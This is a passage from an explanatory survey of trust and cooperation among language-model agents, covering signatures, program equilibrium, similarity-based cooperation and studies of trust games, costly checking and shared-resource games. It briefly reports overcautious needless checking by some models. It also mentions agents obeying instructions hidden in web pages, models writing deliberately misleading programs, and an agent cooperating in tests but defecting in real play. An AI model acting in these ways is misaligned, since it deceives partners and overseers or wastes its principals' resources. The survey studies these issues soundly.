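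In most failed games, someone proposed a deal that met every honest agent's minimum, but it fell one vote short because a hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. A deal could survive one rejection, so an agent that expected the saboteur to reject it should have seen that its own vote would decide the outcome. Only 0.8% of these holdouts recognized this in their private reasoning. Some reasoned instead that the deal would fail whatever they did, because the saboteur would vote against it.

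Gemini gained less, although its most accurate scores were better than Grok's. It improved by at most 16 points, and the instructions made no significant difference to it. When it cast a deciding rejection, it usually ignored its trust scores or set them aside.

Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may reason better about votes. Still, the result shows a limit of the threshold formula. An agent can use the formula to decide when to rely on one other party. In a vote, it also has to work out how the others' likely choices change the effect of its own, and a trust score is only one input to that.

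### Proof of identity

A good record is useful only if it belongs to the agent now asking for work. *Digital signatures* can partly establish this. An agent or its owner keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The holder of the private key uses it to make a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if one letter of the message has changed, and it is practically impossible to produce a signature that passes without the private key.

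A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It also gives the recipient evidence to show others. If the test agent signs "all tests passed" and the release agent later finds that the test agent never ran them, the test agent's owner will have trouble denying that the report came from its system.

A valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. Xiong and colleagues make the same point about website certificates, which confirm a site's address but don't show how its owner behaves. A signature also doesn't show who or what is using the key, since a thief may have copied it or a developer may have replaced the model that uses it. Even the right agent may sign a message its principal would never have approved, after reading instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. And an old signed message can pass as new when someone resends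 it, unless it includes a date or a number that works only once.

Anyone can also make a new pair of keys for free, so signatures alone don't stop someone from taking a new identity or creating many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a human principal in a way that other agents can see. Forty glowing reviewers with the same principal would then count as one. Somebody must check who the principals are, which is a matter for identity standards. Signatures alone are easier to arrange, and some agents devised their own signing scheme in July 2026.

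### Reading the other program

People can never fully inspect each other's intentions, but a program's code determines what it does. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two people send programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither person could score more by sending a different program.

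Tennenholtz's best-known example is a program that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both people send CliqueBot, each scores 3. If one of them switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

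CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that rewriting a program defeats the comparison even if the program behaves exactly as before. Two CliqueBots would defect against each other if one had an extra comment in its code.

#### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program's code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it as long as its rules of proof are sound, because it only cooperates with programs that will cooperate with it.

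It is harder to see what happens when DupocBot plays a copy of itself. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on whether the other finds the same proof about it. It seems that neither could ever get started. But *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they can. It applies to formal systems of the kind mathematicians use for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. The argument runs as follows:

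1. Let *P* be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. Suppose that *P* has a proof. DupocBot's search would find the proof, and DupocBot would cooperate, so *P* would be true.
3. The formal system can go through step 2 itself by examining DupocBot's code. So it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
5. Each copy finds this proof and cooperates.

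Because DupocBot only looks for proofs up to a certain length, the full argument needs a version of the theorem that keeps track of proof length. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument works if the maximum length is large enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean.

They also studied CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier. The same argument applies with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each finds a proof of the other's defection. When CupodBot plays DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, as Duclaux and colleagues were the first to prove. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped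 statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices, and DupocBot can't be the one that gets exploited.

Duclaux and colleagues proved how such programs would play instead of running them, because searching through every proof up to the necessary length would take far too long. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly.

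#### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple solution in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and does whatever the other did.

When the program plays a copy of itself, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain has 1/ε levels on average, or ten if ε = 0.1. The last level cooperates, the level above copies it, and so on up to the real game, where both programs cooperate and each score 3.

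A program that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates straight away, and 1 the rest of the time. Its average score is

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 0.5, so an opponent gains nothing by always defecting. An opponent that sometimes cooperates could still gain at the top of that range. If ε is 0.5 and the opponent cooperates at random half the time, Oesterheld's program cooperates three quarters of the time, and the opponent averages 3.125. An ε of one third or less removes this advantage too.

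Glass says later theory identified this kind of simulation as the robust route to program equilibrium. It doesn't depend on wording or require a search for proofs. But one program must be able to run the other exactly as it will run in the real game.

### Similar programs and copies

Two agents may know that they are alike even if they can't read each other's code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) that a single number for how much two programs differ can be enough for them to cooperate.

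In their example, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Now suppose one player lowers hers by a small amount *d*. The gap between the thresholds is now *d*, so her program defects with probability 2*d* and the other's with probability *d*. In this version of the game, defecting always adds 1 point to a player's own score and takes 3 from the other's. She gains 2*d* from her own defections but loses 3*d* because the gap makes the other program defect too, so she ends up worse off.

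When the researchers trained simple neural networks on such games from a random start, the networks usually ended up defecting. The networks found partly cooperative solutions when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

If an agent knows that the other agent is an exact copy and will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. It is under *evidential decision theory*, because choosing to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but not under *causal decision theory*, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting scores more whatever the other does.

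In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) extend the evidential view to agents that are only partly alike. Suppose two agents are set to cooperate, and if one switches to defecting, the other also switches with probability *b*. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The expected payoff from switching is then 1 × *b* + 5 × (1 − *b*), or 5 − 4*b*. This is below 3 whenever *b* is above one half, so the agent does better by cooperating.

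Researchers told nine language models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%, and had them play the prisoner's dilemma once. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the modern models defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then less and less as similarity rose further. Each figure rests on only ten samples, but the differences between models are large.

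The same experiments give a good reason not to rely on this. The researchers told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how an opponent will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that the score was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. The models also rated each other as very similar after reading each other's answers and reasoning on a test of hard academic questions, even though their answers often disagreed. An agent might be able to exploit such a model just by claiming to be like it.

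### Can language models use each other's code?

Language models can at least read code well enough for the simpler methods. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved a lot since then.

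In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them, and each could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Copies instructed to deceive wrote programs designed to mislead a reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma where successful types became more common, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, so reading each other's code evidently doesn't rule out deception.

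Glass replaced code with plain language. Each of nine short documents described how a player would decide whether to share a sum of money with another player or keep it all, and a language model applied each document to each of the others. The winning policy shared with exactly those players that would share with it, and the policy of always keeping the money came last. Plain language removes CliqueBot's problem with wording, since a model can recognise the same policy in different words. But the model can misread a policy, and outside such a tournament nothing forces an agent to follow the document it shows to others.

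This last problem is much of why the theorems don't apply directly to language models. A language model's "code" in the relevant sense is mostly its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Companies often keep these secret. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that even if the weights are public, a model would have to take in another model at least as large as itself, whereas neural networks usually work on inputs far smaller than they are. DupocBot would also need a proof of what the other model will do, and nobody knows how to derive one from a large model's weights.

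An agent's program includes its instructions, memory and tools as well as its weights, so two agents with the same weights can act quite differently. Kundu and colleagues count an agent as an exact copy only if it has the same model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompt, which is rare in practice.

Testing another agent is easier than reading its program, but it gives only partial information, which Duclaux and colleagues prove can be useless. If each player can change what its program does in the real game without changing what the other observes, the possible outcomes are the same as if nobody had observed anything, and in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. An agent that can recognise a test can do this by cooperating in every test and defecting in the real game.

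A language-model agent could avoid some of these difficulties by writing a short program and committing to let it make the decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner favour such programs because others can inspect and test them, and sometimes verify them formally. The other agent then doesn't need to understand the model that wrote the program, but it does need assurance that only this program will make the choice.

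## How do language-model agents gain, lose and regain trust in each other?

An agent that has no reputation score for a peer and can't see the peer's code can still learn from experience whether to check that peer's work. Researchers have begun to measure how language models do this without being given a formula.

Asking models how much they trust others is a poor way to measure their trust. Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave 19 models a questionnaire with items such as "It is easy for me to trust others", then had them delegate tasks to characters in simulated scenarios. The questionnaire scores didn't predict the delegation. They were mostly high, probably because training pushes models to agree with kind-sounding statements. Llama 2 7B scored low on the questionnaire but delegated generously whatever the evidence, while Qwen2.5 7B did the opposite. People's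 statements about whom they trust often don't match their choices either.

In earlier studies, from around 2024, models played Berg's trust game, and the more advanced models played roughly as people do. But like single-round games with people, these studies couldn't show trust changing.

### Paying a coin to check

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents pay to avoid relying on their teammates. Four agents, A to D, try to escape from a locked room. Each knows the answer to its own arithmetic puzzle, and the password consists of all four answers. For the other puzzles, an agent sees only sealed capsules, marked with the names of the agents who endorse the answer inside. Each agent starts with four coins and makes one move per round:

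- *Pass*, which does nothing.
- *Verify*, which costs a coin. The agent sees another puzzle and solves it. If its answer matches the one in the capsule, it adds its name, and otherwise it opens a rival capsule.
- *Volunteer*, which submits a password made from the capsules. If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and dead agents score nothing.

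An agent can therefore submit a password without having seen three of the four answers, and it trusts a teammate for every capsule it leaves unchecked. A, B and C all run the model under test, while D is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule. The others can infer that D is wrong only from a rival capsule for D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

A model that rarely checks may just be careless, so Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that played by the same rules but carried nothing over from earlier games. The ordinary version kept a running summary from game to game. Chen counts only the difference between the two as trust, and makes no claim about what the models believe.

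The table gives the average number of checks per game by A, B and C together, leaving out games in which D was wrong.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

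With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed its checking. GPT-5.4 mini made 0.8 fewer checks per game, and Chen's paper contradicts itself on whether that drop is statistically significant.

These figures are better evidence that the agents learned to trust a team that included D than that they learned to trust D itself. Agents usually checked the first two puzzles first, so without memory only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were of D. Most of the checks that disappeared must have been of teammates running the same model.

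### After a failure

D failed once in the first game, before the other models had come to trust it, and that made their trust harder to earn later. Opus and GPT-5.1 ended up checking more than they did when they trusted D, but less than they did without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it did without memory. Sonnet's total amount of checking didn't change.

Chen tested whether established trust breaks by having D answer correctly for three games and then fail twice. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game on this schedule, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87 compared with 2.20.

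The models also differed in whom they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, an equal share for each of the four puzzles, so they checked D no more often than teammates who had never failed. But when D failed in the first two games, both aimed more than half of their later checks at D, so they evidently can single out an unreliable teammate given enough evidence.

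The timing of the failures mattered as well as the number. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24%, no higher than after a single failure. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so bunching the failures mainly changed whom the agents checked. Chen's averages for the second schedule include three games in which D had failed only once so far, which may explain part of Opus's gap but can't explain much of Sonnet's.

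A rule that only counts evidence wouldn't behave this way. The beta score is the same for both schedules, or slightly lower for the spread-out failures if it includes a forgetting factor, because one of those failures is more recent. Chen's explanation is that the agents remember a short summary of what happened, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" while two scattered ones rarely form a pattern. An experimenter could test this by giving the agents a plain list of D's results instead of a summary.

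A good record before the failures helped D with one model and hurt it with others. Chen compared the last three games of series in which D failed twice at the start with the last three of series in which it failed twice after three good games. Opus aimed fewer checks at D when the good games came first (39%, compared with 55% when the failures came first). GPT-5.1 aimed more (92%, compared with 82%), and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro (43%, compared with 21%).

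Trust also recovered more slowly than it formed. Models checked a reliable D less within a few games, but after a failure most didn't return to their lowest level of checking by the end of the eleven games. This matches the direction of Slovic's asymmetry principle in people. Nobody appears to have run this game with human players, so we can't say whether people would regain trust faster or care as much about timing. D is a script, so it can't apologise or explain itself, as people often do when they try to repair trust.

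### When checking is fatal

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and scored the lowest on every schedule. On the schedules with failures, its agents checked 5.6 times per game and volunteered 0.86 times, while GPT-5.1's checked 1.9 times and volunteered 1.69 times. Only 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Of Flash's deaths, 99% happened because nobody volunteered and 1% came from a wrong password. A check uses up a turn as well as a coin, so when every agent checks, nobody submits a password and an agent dies.

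Chen concludes that agents should calibrate their trust, extending it when a teammate has earned it and withdrawing it when the teammate fails. Chen does not consider forcing agents to check each other as much as possible a safety policy. Chen also proposes testing models for calibrated trust before deployment, which would require only ordinary access to the model and modest computing power.

I think that is right for work with deadlines, but the game exaggerates the case against caution. A wrong password and a round of hesitation each kill one agent, so extra caution can never save much. If a wrong password killed the whole team, Flash's habits might look sensible.

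A model could also score well without learning much trust. When D was always right, GPT-5.4 mini learned little but scored 3.44 coins per agent, ahead of Opus (3.39) and Sonnet (3.08), because it had checked so little to begin with. How well a model's policy worked also depended on how reliable D was. With a reliable D, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost tied for first place at 3.79, but it fell to 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet fell only to 2.71.

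These results come from five runs per model with a reliable D and ten for each failure schedule, all using easy arithmetic and one set of payoffs. The large drops in checking are statistically solid, but the rankings of models are only descriptive.

### How much checking is right?

Chen compares each model with its own behaviour, which can show that trust changed but not whether it changed by the right amount. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which the right amount can be calculated. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row about imperfect partners, such as whether to delegate a job, check it, help with it or take it over. The scenario states all the odds and costs, so the researchers could work backwards from the last decision to find the choice with the lowest expected total cost at every step.

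GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with Claude Sonnet 5 at 62.3%. So a model can be almost perfectly calibrated, at least when someone has written out the rules.

Needless checking was a common mistake. A check is worth buying only if its result could change a later decision and that possible change is worth more than the price. In 32 scenarios, a model could test one of two partners before the work began, but neither test was worth buying. Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of these scenarios, and Gemini did in 26. All the models together made 108 such purchases, and 61 of those tests would have been useless even if they were free. In another case, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average.

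Some models also failed to learn about partners from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on just one adviser. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 rather than 1.860), but it didn't reveal which adviser had been right. Over all three steps, relying on one adviser had the lower cost (8.681 rather than 9.282). In the 15 scenarios with this structure, Sol made the better first choice every time, Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never.

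Seven of these scenarios had a matching version that offered similar information through a paid audit. Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven, but never chose the ordinary work that would have given it the same information. How much an agent checks is therefore a poor measure of how well it calibrates its trust.

Some models also responded to evidence but overreacted. In one pair of histories, the best choice after a partner's success was to keep the ordinary contract, and the best choice after a failure was a contract that rewards performance. Sonnet 5 and Gemini were one step too cautious both times, choosing the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guarantee after a failure.

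Telling the models exactly how likely each partner was to be good helped little. Given this information in 24 scenarios, Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. Similarly, Sarker and colleagues found that accurate trust scores alone didn't produce significantly more deals in negotiations.

Chu and Huang ran each scenario once per model, and the partners existed only as odds stated in a text. They based some of the tasks on experiments with people but report no human scores, so their results don't show whether people buy fewer worthless checks than the models do.

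### What models expect in return

Trust also depends on what an agent expects before it has any evidence. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated this for 20 models, using the trust game:

1. The model reads five past exchanges and predicts what share of the money the next second mover will return.
2. The researchers use that prediction to generate five new exchanges at random.
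3. The model reads the new exchanges and predicts again, and so on for 30 rounds.

Five exchanges contain little information, so the effect of the starting values fades. The predictions settle around whatever the model tended to expect anyway.

GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the returns of human second movers, which average about 37%. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people give. The predictions of some models, such as Qwen2.5 72B, formed two separate clusters.

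Yan and colleagues have little evidence for treating these results as a measure of how far the models themselves repay trust. The prompt asked each model to imagine being an economist and predict what someone else would return. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 play the second mover, but this showed little, because three versions of a statistical model matched its returns about equally well. The correlation was 0.823 for the version that started from GPT-4.1's own expectations, 0.817 for the one that started from human data, and 0.794 for the one that started from no particular expectation.

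GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on how the prompt described the first mover. It predicted that someone neither warm nor competent would get back 18% of the money. Competence alone added about 2 percentage points, and warmth alone added about 16. Someone with both would get back 45%. Psychologists have found that people also give priority to warmth, but the researchers used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for human players, so they didn't directly test whether its predictions matched people's behavior.

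Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, looked for such associations inside a model. They had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which an engineer called Katherine trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 in which she doesn't. They fed the stories to another model, GPT-J-6B, and averaged its internal activity for each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents trust. They did the same for related concepts, such as competence and honesty, and scored how closely each direction matched the one for trust, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

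The concepts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory scored highest, averaging 0.73, followed by those in Marsh's at 0.70. Those in an organisational theory by Mayer and colleagues scored lowest, averaging 0.45, because they include benevolence (−0.14) and willingness to take a risk (−0.85). Taken at face value, these scores mean that GPT-J represents trust as confidence in a competent partner, with no link to goodwill or vulnerability, which would be far from Baier's account.

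I don't put much weight on this. Many of the scores may just reflect the difference between stories about good colleagues and stories about bad ones. A fifth of the pairs in a separate set of general concepts, which included happiness and patience, also scored above 0.6. GPT-J is small and dates from 2021, and the experiment didn't test how it treats a partner.

### Does it matter who the partner is?

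Models tend to prefer text that models wrote. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two products, two academic papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. When GPT-4 had written the model's version, the models chose it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. People chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time, but these figures come from only 13 research assistants. The difference disappeared for film summaries written by GPT-3.5.

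The models didn't know who had written what, so this doesn't show loyalty to their own kind. They also showed no clear preference for their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The data can't rule out a preference smaller than about four points. The models seem to share a taste in prose, which would still give an agent an advantage over a person when it pitches to another agent.

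In a study of 40 people, Sun and El Ali (2025) found that participants trusted health information more when a language model had written it, but also trusted it more when it was labelled as human-written. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and models trusted identical text more when it was labelled as human-written.

Other judgements seem less sensitive to labels, at least in models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments. People gave comments containing fallacies 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 2.53 when it named an AI. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between labels. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask the models how much they trusted the commenter, so these results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues. A label might change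 a model's stated trust without changing its assessment of an argument.

People are reluctant to cooperate with a known bot, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 people also trusted a partner less when they knew it was a language model.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) ran a similar test on models. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about people who use AI assistants. The texts for one copy described these users as mostly wanting to help others, and the texts for another described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. Each copy then played the first mover in a trust game with $10, against a partner described as a person, a user of AI assistants or an AI agent.

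The copy trained on exploitative users expected less back from all three kinds of partner, including AI agents, even though the training documents were about human users. But the difference in how much money the copies sent was smaller for AI agents than for people.

The AI label could outweigh the partner's record. After reading about ten fair exchanges, the distrustful copy sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to an AI user with the same history. The other copy sent the AI user about $8.60, even though it didn't forecast a better return.

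After ten exploitative exchanges, the distrustful copy sent 8 cents to a person and $7.19 to a random device that had returned just as little, so it wasn't just responding to the odds. People also tend to accept a risk from chance more readily than the same risk from another person, which economists call betrayal aversion. The gap was smaller in a second model, OLMo, which sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

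Similar values may also build trust. In *Value-based large language model agent simulation for mutual evaluation of trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) gave pairs of agents particular values, let them talk, and asked them to rate each other. The results supported the hypothesis that similar values bring agents closer, as they do people. But the agents only reported their trust, and Plebe found that reported trust may not predict whom an agent would rely on.

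## Do machines cooperate more or less than people do?

In the same game, some language models cooperate most of the time and others almost never do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple fixed strategies. As before, players earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting alone. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%.

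Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Cooperation was more closely related to a model's developer than to its size or reasoning ability, so training seems to matter a great deal. A company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection roughly double, from about 50% to 94%. Affonso exaggerates this change by warning that the new model would defect 33 times as often.

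Affonso also gives a human cooperation rate of about 37%, but that figure comes from games people played only once, so it is weak evidence of what they would do over ten rounds. Fair comparisons are rare because cooperation also depends on the players' instructions, how much they remember, whom they play against and whether they expect to meet again.

### Why meeting again matters

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner. The partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, your expected total is

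3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If you always defect, you get 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is one half or more. If δ is 0.8, cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9. If δ is 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25.

Against a more forgiving partner, the future has to matter more for cooperation to be the best choice. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies whatever you did last. Alternating between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, and steady cooperation matches or beats this only if δ is at least two thirds. Against a partner that always defects, or one that can't remember what you did, you do best by defecting whatever δ is. A purely selfish player should therefore cooperate in some settings and defect in others, so a low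 cooperation rate is weak evidence about how selfish a model is.

A known last round can also undermine cooperation. If the game ends after round ten, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so two selfish players will both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But it holds only if each player is sure that the other will follow it. A player who thinks the other might reciprocate can gain by cooperating for a while and defecting at the end.

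Gemini 3 Pro played much like this in Affonso's ten-round games. It cooperated 86.9% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% through round nine, and then dropped to zero. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may not be applying the backward argument. Spelling out the argument in the prompt would be an easy way to test which explanation is right.

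### What makes selfish models cooperate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximize their own points and had them play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models played a game only once, all the modern ones defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

The researchers then changed the rules in several ways. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with a 0.8 chance of another round. In another, players changed partners each round but could see their new partner's recent record. The other two versions let the models design their own solution, by proposing one each and voting on which to use:

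- A *mediator* plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It can promise to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect if only one does.
- A *contract* moves points between players. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave 2 points each and a lone defector got 3. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1, so it would have done better to cooperate.

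The table shows the average results over all four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, with their own records | 0.32 |
| New partners, with records of their past partners too | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
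| Contract | 0.80 |

In theory, all these rules except the single round can support full cooperation. The models had the most trouble cooperating when their partners changed, and more information about those partners made this worse. This is discouraging for open markets of agents, where most dealings are between strangers with track records.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that scored well became more common. When the same partners met repeatedly, the score rose to 0.99 because the models that defected too much died out. In the one-round games, selection instead removed the more cooperative models.

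Memory can also hurt cooperation between fixed partners. *The Memory Curse* (2026) let copies of seven models see between 0 and 80 past rounds of four games, and told them that another round was very likely (a 99% chance, for example). Longer recall reduced cooperation, even though the formula above implies that such a high chance of another round should make cooperation easy to sustain. This may be because a long history is more likely to contain a defection for a model to focus on.

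### Early experiments on groups

Two studies from 2024 looked at cooperation in whole groups of language-model agents. For Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, the question was whether a group could develop a norm of generosity over time. They used a donor game:

1. Twelve agents each write a strategy and receive 10 units of a resource.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form random pairs. One agent in each pair can give up some of its units, and the other receives double that amount.
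3. The donor sees what share the recipient gave away in its last turn as donor, what that recipient's partner gave before that, and so on for up to three steps. No two agents meet twice, so kindness can pay off only through reputation.
4. The richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own, and join the next generation.

After ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had become much richer on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. But Claude's success depended on how much the first generation gave away, which averaged 50% to 54% of its resources in the three runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed.

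Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their wealth to punish a recipient, who lost twice the amount spent. Claude's groups did better with this option, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and made themselves much poorer.

Selection may not have caused Claude's improvement. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the group might have become more generous even if the survivors had been chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection, which Vallinder and Hughes had acknowledged, and addresses it by including a condition without selection in its own experiment.

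*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used GovSim to test whether agents could avoid using up a shared resource. In the version it describes most fully, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. Starting with a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

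Most of the 15 models quickly depleted the resource. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishing game and two similar games. The failures happened partly because many models didn't work out how their catch would affect the stock. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did helped a lot, and letting them talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. But when a greedy newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

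Newer models still don't reliably preserve a shared resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found that, in one setting, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted 10.8 rounds on average, while groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents lasted 2.8. The paper used a modified version of GovSim, so these numbers aren't comparable with the original GovSim results.

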